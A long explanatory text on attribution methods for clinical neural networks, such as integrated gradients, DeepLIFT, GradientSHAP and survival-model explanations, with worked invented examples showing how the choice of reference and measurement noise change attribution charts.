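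### DeepLIFT, expected gradients and GradientSHAP

DeepLIFT also compares a patient with a reference, but it runs the network once on each instead of following a path between them. It records how much each hidden unit's input and output change between the two runs, then divides the change in output by the change in input. This ratio, called a multiplier, replaces the unit's slope in a single backward pass.

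For lactate in the invented network, the total input to each hidden unit rises by 3.5. The output of ReLU(L − 1) also rises by 3.5, from 0.5 to 4, so its multiplier is 1. The output of ReLU(L − 3) rises only from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3.5 = 0.571. The weights from these units to the output are 2 and −2, so the combined multiplier is 2 − 1.143 = 0.857. This equals the average gradient from integrated gradients and gives the same contribution of 3.0, without computing gradients at hundreds of points.

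The shortcut costs DeepLIFT its implementation invariance. Derivatives obey the chain rule exactly, but ratios of finite changes do not, so the answer can depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Consider two small networks:

f = ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂))  g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g have the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with an all-zero reference, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Sundararajan and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue against DeepLIFT, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the same objection. The objection is fair, but in a hospital the network's internal layout usually stays fixed, so two attribution charts for one patient would not differ for this reason.

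Shrikumar and colleagues object in turn that integrated gradients can be highly misleading. For the function min(x₁, x₂), for example, the method gives one input all the credit although both are relevant. DeepLIFT's basic rule has the same fault, so they offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which passes positive and negative changes through each unit separately and comes closer to the Shapley value.

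Both methods depend on a single reference. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, propose averaging integrated gradients over many references drawn from the data. They call the method expected gradients:

contributionᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

To avoid working out a full path for every reference, the computer picks a random reference patient x′ and a random α between 0 and 1, takes one gradient, and repeats. With a finite number of draws, the contributions add up only approximately to the patient's output minus the average output over the references. If the typical patient were the only reference, a draw with α below 0.43 would give the invented patient's lactate a contribution of 7, and any other draw would give 0. The average would settle near 3.0 only after many draws.

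Erion and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether an attribution finds the features that matter to the network. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, but mostly by small margins. On one typical measure, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, and the plain gradient 0.10. Averaging gradients along a path, rather than taking the gradient at one point, therefore improved the results far more than using many references instead of one.

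Several software packages use the name GradientSHAP, or GradSHAP, for essentially the same average over random references and random points. Some versions also add a little noise to the patient's values. The method only approximates SHAP values. With more draws, its results approach averaged integrated gradients, which for min(x₁, x₂) are still 1 and 0 rather than the SHAP values of ½ and ½.

### Survival curves

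Many clinical networks predict when an event will happen as well as whether it will. A survival network outputs a curve S(t | x), the probability that patient x is still alive at time t, so one number per feature is not enough. *SurvSHAP(t)* (2022) was the first method to present its contributions as functions of time. It samples combinations of features, which becomes slow when there are many features. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, ICML 2025) replaces the sampling with gradients.

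GradSHAP(t) applies GradientSHAP at several time points. The contributions at time t add up to the patient's predicted survival, S(t | x), minus the average S(t | x′) over reference patients drawn from the data. A positive contribution therefore raises predicted survival relative to that average, whereas on a chart of risk it would indicate higher risk.

The contributions change over time even when a feature's effect on the hazard, the rate of death at a given moment among patients still alive, stays constant. At the start everyone is alive, so all the survival curves equal 1 and the contributions are 0. The contributions grow as the curves separate and shrink again as the curves all approach 0. A taller bar at two years than at two months is therefore not evidence that the feature has become more dangerous.

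To test whether the method could detect an effect that changes over time, Langbein and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients with one feature whose effect on the hazard switched direction at time 2, then trained three kinds of network on the data. Gradients revealed the switch in CoxTime and DeepHit, which allow effects to vary over time, but not in DeepSurv, which assumes that the ratio of two patients' hazards never changes and so could not learn the switch. The explanations were accurate in all three cases because they described the network rather than the patients. In CoxTime, however, part of the changing effect appeared in the contributions of other features.

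In a speed test with up to 30 features, GradSHAP(t) was much faster than SurvSHAP(t), and its contributions added up accurately even with few points on each path. An accurate sum does not show that the total is divided correctly among the features. A simulation with five features of known, increasing strength provides better evidence. Over 300 test patients, GradSHAP(t) and SurvSHAP(t) ranked the features almost identically and in agreement with the simulated effects, unlike SurvLIME, which fits a simple survival model near each patient.

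Langbein and colleagues then applied the method to a DeepHit network that predicts survival with glioma, a type of brain tumour, from microscope images, age, sex and two genetic markers. They trained it on 1,239 samples, and it correctly ordered about 71% of comparable pairs of patients in the test data. One 43-year-old man had a mutation in an IDH gene but lacked a chromosome change called 1p/19q codeletion. The mutation and the codeletion are both associated with a better prognosis. His predicted survival was above average in the early months and below average later. The IDH mutation contributed positively throughout, though less at later times, and the image contributed negatively. The directions for the two markers match what doctors know about glioma, but one patient is not enough to test the method. Langbein and colleagues also warn that these explanations do not imply causal relationships.

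### Explaining a rise in risk

A hospital alert often goes off because a patient's risk has risen. The natural reference is then the same patient when staff last checked, rather than a typical patient, because staff already know about the problems the patient arrived with and want to know what has changed since that check.

Suppose the invented patient had a lactate of 2, a heart rate of 90 and no vasopressor twelve hours ago. The log-odds were −0.2 then (a risk of 45%) and are 2.2 now (90%). Integrated gradients divides the rise of 2.4 into +2.0 for lactate, −0.4 for heart rate and +0.8 for the vasopressor. If the earlier lactate had already been 4, lactate would contribute nothing to the rise, but it would still be the main reason the patient's risk is higher than a typical patient's.

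*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019) adapted gradient methods to this question and tested them on more than 50,000 intensive-care hospitalisations from MIMIC-III, a public research database. An alert went off if a patient's predicted risk of dying in hospital rose to at least 1.5 times its level at 12 hours after admission and reached at least 20%. Each method selected three recent laboratory results or vital signs to explain the alert. An intensive-care doctor and two medical students together reviewed 40 alerts and more than 800 selected results, judging whether each result showed that the patient had got worse.

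| Method | Share of its three picks that raters accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.16–0.33 |
| Plain gradients | 0.31 | 0.23–0.39 |
| Attention weights | 0.33 | 0.23–0.43 |
| Odds ratio of recent results | 0.52 | 0.42–0.62 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.47–0.68 |

Integrated gradients clearly did better than plain gradients. It also did slightly better than the odds ratio, a simple statistic that measures how strongly a range of values is associated with death across all patients, but that lead is too small to mean much with 40 alerts.

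One case suggests how integrated gradients and the odds ratio differ. In a patient with presumed sepsis, the predicted risk rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The version of the odds ratio that allows for earlier readings highlighted a high temperature, a low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The oxygen level had not changed, and the researchers suspected that it counted as a danger sign because patients on ventilators often have it. Integrated gradients highlighted the low urine output and two blood-pressure readings, and the raters accepted all three. The blood-pressure readings were only somewhat low in absolute terms, but they had fallen from 72 to 55 and from 95 to 74.

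The raters judged whether the results were medically convincing, not whether the network had used them. They also could not check what had caused an alert, because the explanations came from different networks than the one that triggered the alerts. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may therefore not be faithful to the alerts. A second test avoided human judgement by having a network detect acute kidney injury, which the researchers defined from creatinine and urine output, so only those two measurements could be correct explanations. In this test, the advantage of integrated gradients over plain gradients almost disappeared. Integrated gradients ranked one of the two measurements first in 55% of cases, compared with 53% for the odds ratio, 52% for plain gradients and 10% for random choice.

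### What a positive contribution means for the model

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* says that completeness gives the size and sign of a contribution their meaning. A contribution of +3.0 for lactate means that the method assigns lactate 3.0 of the 3.6 difference between the two predictions. The sign of a contribution need not match the direction the score would move if the feature rose. Heart rate, for example, has a contribution of −0.2 but a slope of +0.02.

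A feature can have a positive contribution even when raising its value would lower the score. Suppose a network adds the term (K − 4)² to its log-odds, where K is potassium in millimoles per litre, so that both low and high values raise the risk. If a patient's potassium is 2.5 and the reference is 4, the term is 2.25 for the patient and 0 for the reference, so potassium contributes +2.25. But the slope at 2.5 is 2 × (2.5 − 4) = −3, so entering a slightly higher potassium would lower the score. Someone who took the positive contribution as a reason to enter a lower value would raise the score instead.

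Dividing the contribution by the change in the feature is only a partial remedy. It gives the average slope along the path, which for heart rate is −0.2 / −10 = +0.02, the correct value. It also gives the right sign for potassium with a reference of 4, but fails with other references.

| Reference potassium | Contribution | Average slope on the path | Slope at the patient's 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
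| 4.0 | +2.25 | −1.5 | −3 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 6.0 | −1.75 | +0.5 | −3 |

A reference of 5.5 is as far above 4 as the patient's value of 2.5 is below it, so the two get the same score and potassium contributes nothing. The chart would have no bar for potassium, although the slope of the score at 2.5 has not changed. With a reference of 6, the average slope has the opposite sign from the slope at 2.5. Each of the three contributions correctly measures how the patient's score differs from the score at that reference, but none depends only on how the score behaves near 2.5.

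Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, with an all-black image as the reference. The edges of lesions got positive contributions and their interiors got negative ones. Because no pixel can be darker than black, a negative contribution means that brightening those pixels lowered the score on average along the path. It does not mean that the interior of a lesion is a sign of health. Sundararajan and colleagues interpret the pattern as the network focusing on the boundary of the lesion.

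### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem with potassium is general. They ask whether someone who sees only a feature's contribution can tell how the network would respond to a change in that feature, for example whether raising it would raise or lower the score, or whether the score would change at all.

Their main theorem has three conditions. First, the method must be complete and linear. Linear here means that if a network is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet this condition. Second, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and at least some of the reference values must lie outside the small range that the question is about. Third, the set of networks under consideration must include networks that combine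 any local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Networks that can only compute a weighted sum do not, and for them the slope can be inferred from the contribution.

Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the patient and any number, some network in the set behaves that way near the patient and has that number as the feature's contribution. The potassium example shows why. When the output is a sum of one-feature functions, completeness and linearity force potassium's contribution to be its function's value at 2.5 minus the function's value at 4. The value at 4 can be changed while the function stays the same between 2.3 and 2.7. Potassium's contribution can therefore be any number, while the response to a small change in the patient's potassium stays the same.

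Therefore, no rule based on the contribution alone can reliably separate two behaviours, such as rising and falling. By the theorem, the rule's worst-case success rate on rising networks and its worst-case success rate on falling networks add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

This is a worst case over every network in the set, so it does not show that the contributions in one trained network are noise. Someone who knows more about the network than its contributions may also do better. The result does not apply to the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove always answers the question correctly for small enough changes, because that is what a gradient measures. They also show that the worst case is not rare. For the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve and a suitable spread of references, the contribution at x = 1 has the opposite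 sign to the slope in at least a quarter of cases.

To test ordinary networks, the researchers trained ten on each of eight standard, non-clinical datasets. Five were tables on subjects such as wine, credit and abalone, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, a method that fits a straight-line model near the example, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

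The experiments probably somewhat understate how well integrated gradients can do. To predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, Bilodeau and colleagues compared the raw contribution with a threshold, without dividing by the feature's change from the reference. When the reference is the average, about half the values lie below it, and for those values the contribution has the opposite sign to the slope, even in a plain weighted sum. This reversal cannot happen when the reference is the lowest value of every feature. Consistent with this, integrated gradients generally did better with the lowest values as the reference than with the averages. But it still often did little better than guessing, and many users read the raw sign the same way the experiments did.

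The theorem limits what anyone can infer from contributions that satisfy completeness and linearity, as those from integrated gradients do. Later accounts sometimes misstate it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. Their description is closer to a different result in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated.

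Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the network and then running it repeatedly to find out. They work out how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the question is whether it changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ of the patient. Running the network at n random points in that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real change with a probability of at least

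1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a detection rate of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, the paper's estimate is about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. That is feasible for a small risk network but could be slow for a large one.

A common way to do this for one feature is an individual conditional expectation curve, which resembles a curve in Lek's profile method but keeps the other features at one patient's own values. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2025) extends these curves to survival models, where each value of the feature gives a whole curve over time. In the potassium example, the term falls from 2.25 at a potassium of 2.5 to 1 at 3 and 0 at 4, then rises to 1 at 5 and 2.25 at 5.5. Five runs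 of the network are enough to show this U shape, which was not visible in a single bar.

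## How the choice of reference changes the contributions

Integrated gradients divides the difference between the model's predictions for the patient and for the reference among the inputs, so changing the reference changes both the total difference and the shares. The table gives the contributions against three references for the invented patient, who has a lactate of 5, a heart rate of 70 and a vasopressor running.

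| Invented reference | Risk at the reference | Lactate | Heart rate | Vasopressor | Total (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient (L = 1.5, H = 80, V = 0) | 20% | +3.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +3.6 |
| All zeros (L = 0, H = 0, V = 0) | 2% | +4.0 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +6.2 |
| Sicker patient (L = 6, H = 100, V = 1) | 94% | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The network and the patient are the same in every row. Heart rate has a negative contribution against the typical patient, whose rate is 80, and a positive one against a rate of zero. Lactate goes from the longest bar to no bar in the bottom row, where the reference is a sicker patient, because that patient's lactate of 6 and this patient's 5 both lie on the flat stretch above 3. The vasopressor also has no bar there, since both patients are on it. The bottom row shows only why this patient scores slightly lower than the sicker one, and the slower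 heart rate accounts for the whole difference. It does not show that the network ignores lactate.

The network outputs a 2% risk for the all-zero reference, which describes a person with no heartbeat. A trained network would never have seen such an input, so its output would be an extrapolation with no medical meaning.

Because the invented log-odds are a sum of one term per input, changing the reference shifts an input's contribution by the same amount for every patient. For a second patient with a lactate of 2, lactate contributes 1.0 when the reference is the typical patient and 2.0 when it is all zeros. Both values are 2.0 less than the first patient's. In this network, changing the reference therefore doesn't affect the differences between patients in an input's contribution, but it may change the signs and ranking of contributions within one patient's chart.

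### When inputs interact

Changing the reference can also change how the total is split between the inputs, even when the total stays the same. Suppose a network's output is the product of two inputs, x₁x₂, and a patient's values are (2, 3), so the output is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 along the path from a reference of (0, 0). Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in x₁ gives x₁ a contribution of 3. The same calculation gives x₂ a contribution of 3.

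With a reference of (1, 0), the reference's output is still 0 and the total is still 6. But x₁ now changes by only 1, so it contributes 1.5, and x₂ contributes the other 4.5. For any reference (a, b), the contributions are

x₁: (2 − a)(3 + b)/2  x₂: (3 − b)(2 + a)/2

A reference of (2, 0) gives the whole 6 to x₂, and a reference of (0, 3) gives it all to x₁. The output is 0 at both references, so completeness doesn't help in choosing between them. Changing only the reference value of x₁ also raised the contribution of x₂ from 3 to 4.5.

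Something similar happens in the invented risk network on the probability scale, where all the inputs interact because they pass through the same curve. The vasopressor contributes 12 percentage points against the typical patient and 9 against the all-zero reference, although it is absent from both. The path from all zeros starts at a risk of 2%, where a given rise in log-odds adds very little risk, so the vasopressor's contribution from that part of the path is small.

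Because trained networks usually contain many interactions, an analyst can't convert a chart from one reference to another by subtracting a constant from each bar, and has to run the method again.

### What each reference compares the patient with

| Reference | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Zero | An input with every number at zero, which may mean absent, average or lowest, depending on the coding |
| Population average | One imaginary patient with the average value of every feature |
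| Sample of real patients | The network's average output over those patients |
| Healthy patient | Someone without the disease, who may also differ in age, sex and build |
| Generated healthy version | The same patient with the signs of the disease removed |

Using the population average as the reference can give quite different contributions from using a sample of patients. In a ward where half the patients are like the typical patient and half are like the sicker one, the average patient has a lactate of 3.75, a heart rate of 90 and a vasopressor value of 0.5. A lactate of 3.75 is on the flat stretch, so the invented patient's lactate contributes nothing against this average. Expected gradients instead computes the contributions against each kind of patient and then averages them, which gives +1.5 for lactate, −0.4 for heart rate and +0.4 for the vasopressor.

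The totals also differ, because running the network on averaged inputs is not the same as averaging its outputs. The average patient has a log-odds of 2.2, the same as the invented patient, so the contributions measured against the average patient add up to zero. The average log-odds of the two kinds of patient is 0.7, so the contributions measured against the two kinds add up to 1.5.

An advantage of a sample is that every path starts from a real person, although the points in between may still be unrealistic. But someone has to choose whom to sample. If nine in ten patients on the ward were like the typical patient, lactate would contribute +2.7 instead of +1.5. A sample from intensive care and a sample from the emergency department would give different charts for the same patient, and a hospital could change the bars by replacing its sample with more recent admissions, even if the network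 stayed the same.

With a healthy reference, the contributions include ordinary differences between people. If the reference is a healthy 25-year-old, age could have a large contribution for almost every elderly patient, which would be correct but of little use on a geriatric ward. Using a healthy version of the same patient as the reference avoids this because it keeps the patient's age. For the invented patient, this reference might have a lactate of 1, no vasopressor and the same heart rate of 70. The contributions are then +4.0 for lactate, 0 for heart rate and +0.8 for the vasopressor. Heart rate contributes nothing because whoever built the reference decided that 70 was not part of the illness.

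The choice of reference should depend on what the clinician wants to know. The patient's own earlier measurements are a good reference for explaining an alert, and a sample of the other patients on the ward is better for explaining why this patient ranks above them. Many software packages default to all zeros, which suits a medical question only if zero has a useful meaning for every input.

### Categories that match no patient

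Type of surgery has no natural numerical value, so developers usually use one-hot encoding. The network gets one input per type, with the input for the patient's own type set to 1 and the others set to 0. An all-zero reference therefore describes an operation of no type.

Suppose a network adds 1.0 to the predicted log-odds if the patient has heart surgery, 0.4 for abdominal surgery and 0.1 for skin surgery. With an all-zeros reference, abdominal surgery contributes +0.4 and seems to raise the risk. If we subtract 0.7 from each weight and add 0.7 to the network's constant, every patient's prediction stays the same, because every patient has exactly one type of surgery. But abdominal surgery now contributes −0.3 and seems to lower the risk. The two versions of the network give different outputs only for inputs that no patient can have, such as the all-zeros reference.

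Using a real category as the reference removes the ambiguity. Going from abdominal to heart surgery switches one input off and another on, and their contributions add up to +0.6 with either set of weights. A chart should show that sum as a single bar labelled "heart rather than abdominal surgery".

Huang and colleagues built PRIME-MoE, a network that predicts deaths after surgery. Their November 2026 paper covers 173,990 operations at hospitals in Seoul and Chengdu, and the patient died before discharge in 862 of them. They used integrated gradients with an all-zero reference after standardisation, so zero means the training patients' average for each continuous measurement. This avoids the stopped heart that zero would mean without standardisation, but the reference is still a peculiar operation, in which heart rate, blood pressure and every other continuous measurement stay at their averages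 throughout.

Heart rate had the highest average attribution at both hospitals. Arterial diastolic pressure, oxygen concentration, blood gases and the pressure needed to inflate the lungs also ranked high. Most facts known before the operation, such as age and whether it was an emergency, ranked lower. Because the two hospitals had different patients, their agreement is some evidence that heart rate's top rank is not specific to one dataset. However, the attributions are measured against the average, so a patient whose heart rate stayed at the average throughout would get no contribution from it.

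The captions to the paper's charts warn that the zero reference for categories stands for the absence of each category and matches no real patient, so a bar for one category does not compare it with another. The ranking therefore mixes two kinds of comparison. Heart rate is compared with an average heart rate, while a grade of fitness for surgery is compared with having no grade. It is hard to say what it means for one bar to be longer than the other.

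The flags that mark filled-in values raise a similar problem if they entered the network as plain zeros and ones. A flag of 0 means a fresh measurement, so a reference with every flag at 0 would represent an operation in which staff measured everything every five minutes.

The paper also shows the chart of a 70-year-old woman who had respiratory surgery and a high predicted risk. The attributions for several measurements grew towards the end of the operation. This may be because her measurements drifted further from the average or because the network responds more strongly to later intervals. Huang and colleagues warn against causal readings in general, and against taking this pattern as direct evidence that she was deteriorating.

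### References for diagnosis codes

A health record can also enter a network as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. The networks that read these sequences are often transformers, the type used in language models. A transformer replaces each code with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. Integrated gradients follows a path through the embeddings because there is no halfway point between a code for asthma and no code. Researchers then add up the contributions of the numbers in each embedding to get one score per code.

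*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) describes BERT-LER, a transformer trained on a collection of 75 million patients' records. One of its tasks was to predict which people with well-controlled asthma would lose control of it. The reference was an all-zero embedding, which the paper calls an "uninformative" input.

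It is doubtful that the all-zero embedding is uninformative, because where the embeddings lie relative to zero is arbitrary. Developers could add the same list of numbers to every code's embedding and have the next layer subtract it. The predictions would stay the same, but the all-zero embedding would lie somewhere else relative to the codes, so the contributions could change. The heart-rate example has the same problem, but an embedding has hundreds of dimensions and no unit that would let a clinician notice it.

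The zero reference also has no age and no sex. Du and colleagues report a negative association for ages 10 to 19 relative to other ages, and point out that adolescents tend to have fewer asthma attacks than young children or older adults. The comparison between ages is the useful part of that finding, because the negative sign alone is relative to a patient with no age.

BERT-LER sorts each laboratory result into one of ten bands, from the lowest tenth to the highest, and adds an embedding for the band to the embedding for the test. The zero reference removes both, so a test's contribution combines the fact that it was ordered with what it showed. Du and colleagues caution that doctors order some tests mainly for patients in hospital. They also trained a version that was given which tests a patient had but not the results. Its AUC, the chance that the network ranks a patient who lost control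 above one who did not, was 0.676, compared with 0.682 for the full version, so on this task the results added little to the other information in the record. For predicting low blood sodium, removing the results lowered the AUC from 0.867 to 0.698. A reference that kept each test but gave it a mid-range result would isolate the result's share of the contribution.

*BiPETE* (Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference closer to the individual patient. Its transformer predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from 15 months of records, in 65,643 people with depression and 9,310 with post-traumatic stress disorder. The reference replaces every code with padding, a filler that brings short records up to a standard length, but keeps the order and timing of the patient's visits. The contributions therefore reflect the difference between the patient's record and one with the same visits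 on the same days but no codes.

This makes contributions easier to compare between patients with different numbers of visits. It also means that the timing of the visits gets no bar of its own, because it is the same in the patient and the reference. A clinician who looked only at the chart of codes would therefore not see how heavily the network depends on timing. In the depression group, a version without the number of days between visits scored 77% on a measure of precision and recall, compared with 93% for the full network.

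A record made entirely of padding is probably as far from the training data as an all-zero embedding, because transformers usually learn to skip padding. BiPETE already has a special code for visits with no usable entries, and that code might be a better filler because it appeared during training.

The reference also affects how Lee and colleagues rank the codes. They divide a code's average contribution among patients correctly predicted to develop the disorder by its average among patients correctly predicted not to. This ratio changes when both averages shift by the same amount. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is 3. A reference that lowered both by 0.05 would raise the ratio to 5, although the difference between the averages would stay at 0.2.

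### Healthy versions of the same image

An all-zero reference can hide disease in a medical image. For example, doctors test for swallowing disorders with manometry, in which a thin tube records pressure along the gullet and a computer displays the readings as an image. Some disorders show up as missing pressure, so the diseased part of the image has values close to zero. Calculating each contribution involves multiplying by the difference between the image and the reference. With an all-zero reference, that difference is almost zero in the diseased part, so the contributions there nearly vanish. The same problem can occur with a collapsed lung, which can appear as a dark region on a chest X-ray.

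Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, propose a stricter standard for the reference, semantic missingness. The usual standard, which they call basic missingness, requires only that the network's output for the disease be near neutral at the reference. Semantic missingness also requires the reference to be a plausible medical image close to the patient's own. In practice, the reference is a healthy version of the patient's image, which they call a counterfactual.

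Two propositions support the idea. Let CF* be a perfect healthy version of the patient's image x, identical to x except at the diseased pixels. The first proposition is that, with CF* as the reference, integrated gradients gives all the other pixels a contribution of zero, and the diseased pixels share the whole difference in output. This follows from the formula because the other pixels do not change. The proposition does not show that the split among the diseased pixels is right.

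The other proposition covers imperfect references. If b is any reference, then

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*)‖ ≤ (½L‖x − CF*‖ + G) × ‖b − CF*‖

The double bars denote the distance between two images or two sets of contributions. L limits how fast the gradient can change between images, and G limits the size of the gradient along the paths. The bound has two parts because a different reference alters both factors in the formula, the average gradient and the change that multiplies it. A reference closer to CF* has a smaller upper bound on its error, but its actual error may still be larger than that of a more distant reference. The proof also requires the gradient to change gradually, which fails in a ReLU network like the invented one, where the lactate gradient drops from 2 to 0 at a lactate of 3.

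A perfect healthy version could even hide a fault in the network. Suppose a network has learnt to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the drain used to treat it. If the healthy version repairs the lung but leaves the drain in place, the drain gets a contribution of zero. The chart would look medically sensible even though the network relied on evidence of treatment. With a black reference, the drain could still appear in the chart.

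Perfect versions are not available for real patients, so Geiger and colleagues generated approximate ones in two ways. The first used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They adjusted the code step by step until the disease classifier was 99% confident that the rebuilt image was healthy, or until 50 steps had passed. The second used a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering towards a healthy result. The diffusion model does not use the classifier. This avoids tailoring the reference to the classifier, which might make the classifier's explanations look better than they are.

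They tested the references on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with a collapsed lung and 277 brain scans with a tumour. Specialists had outlined the disease in each image. The table shows the percentage of total attribution that fell outside the outline, so lower is better by this measure.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85 | 92 | 65 |
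| All ones | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Random noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| 50 training images | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| 50 healthy training images | 82 | 92 | 74 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 75 | 85 | 60 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72 | 88 | 61 |

The generated healthy versions did best overall, with the clearest gain in manometry, where missing pressure is part of the disease. A blurred copy did about as well on chest X-rays. Real healthy images from other people helped very little, and on brain scans they did worse than an all-zero reference. The advantage therefore seems to come from keeping the patient's own anatomy rather than from the reference being healthy. Subtracting the healthy version from the image, without using the network's gradients, gave much worse results, with 87% to 97% of the total outside the outline.

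Even with the best reference, most of the attribution fell outside the diseased areas. The quality of the generated images may partly explain this. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure the distance between the generated images and real healthy ones. For brain scans, the distance fell from 1,240 for the diseased images to 291 for the autoencoder's versions. For chest X-rays, it fell only from 414 to 388 with the autoencoder and 348 with diffusion, while two sets of real healthy X-rays were 21 apart. The classifier's features for the generated "healthy" X-rays were therefore still much like those for diseased ones.

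Researchers avoided this problem by inserting tumour-shaped objects into healthy brain scans and training a classifier to detect them, so the untouched scan was a perfect reference. As they moved the reference from that scan through the generated versions to all zeros, the attributions gradually matched the object less closely. This is good evidence that a closer healthy reference concentrates the attribution on the abnormality, at least when the abnormality is the only difference between the two classes.

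With real patients, it's less clear that an attribution should stay inside the outline. The classifier may use information elsewhere in the image, and an accurate attribution should then reveal it. Geiger and colleagues took the attributions computed with the all-zero reference, deleted everything outside the outline, and then altered the image's highest-ranked pixels to see how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. If only the outlined pixels mattered, this edited ranking should have done very well, but it did not do so consistently on any of the three datasets. They point out that the classifier may have used other regions, or that the altered images may have disrupted its predictions. Their outline scores therefore measure how well an attribution matches medical expectations, but not necessarily how well it describes the network.

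### How much the choice matters in practice

Sometimes the choice of reference makes little difference. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) examines a network that detects depression from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The network correctly classified about 91% of the 140 participants, half of whom had depression. The researchers ranked the 19 recording channels by their integrated gradients attributions under two references and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was high in all five rounds of training and testing.

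The paper describes these references inconsistently. Its methods section lists an all-zero signal and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, but its results section lists an all-zero signal and a separate reference for each participant. The finding is also less reassuring than it sounds because Šarčević and Frid discarded the signs of the attributions, then averaged them over time, participants and rounds. Such a summary would hide a sign change like the one in the invented patient's heart-rate attribution, from −0.2 to +1.4, and changes in individual patients could average out.

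*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) tested twelve references on ordinary photographs, using two image networks, EVA-02 and ResNet101. Each attribution's score is its overlap with the outlined object, meaning the area shared by the highlighted pixels and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. The table gives scores for seven of the references.

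| Reference | EVA-02 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros (black) | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| All ones | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Average of each colour channel | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.097 | 0.154 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.032 | 0.158 |
| Image cut into windows and shuffled | 0.027 | 0.137 |

The choice hardly mattered among references of a single constant colour: all five that the researchers tried gave overlaps within about 8% of one another on each network. It mattered more for noise and shuffled images. Gaussian noise cut the overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 but left it almost unchanged on ResNet101, while uniform noise gave ResNet101 its best score. A reference that works well on one network may therefore work badly on another, so a developer can't rely on a published comparison to choose one.

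One reason not to apply the favorable results for constant references to clinical charts is that Myana and colleagues tested their own variant of integrated gradients. The variant divides each change in output along the path among the pixels according to their squared gradients. Unlike plain integrated gradients, it does not multiply by the difference between the image and the reference, so a black pixel can get a share even when the reference is black. That multiplication changed the sign of the invented patient's heart-rate bar and hides missing pressure in manometry. The variant therefore avoids the most direct way a reference affects the result.

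The overlap score is also coarse. Two attributions can cover the same fraction of an object while highlighting different parts of it. Similarly, two attribution charts for a septic patient can both show lactate and heart rate prominently but differ on whether heart rate raised the model's score.

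## How noise in the measurements changes the attribution

A laboratory that measures the lactate in one blood sample twice may get 2.95 and then 3.05. The table shows how the invented network responds to each reading when the heart rate is 70, a vasopressor is running and the typical patient is the reference.

| Lactate reading | Log-odds | Risk | Lactate gradient | Lactate contribution (integrated gradients) |
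|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.95 | 2.1 | 89% | 2 | +2.9 |
| 3.05 | 2.2 | 90% | 0 | +3.0 |

The prediction barely changes, but its gradient with respect to lactate drops from 2 to 0. On a chart of gradients, lactate would have the longest bar after the first reading and no bar after the second.

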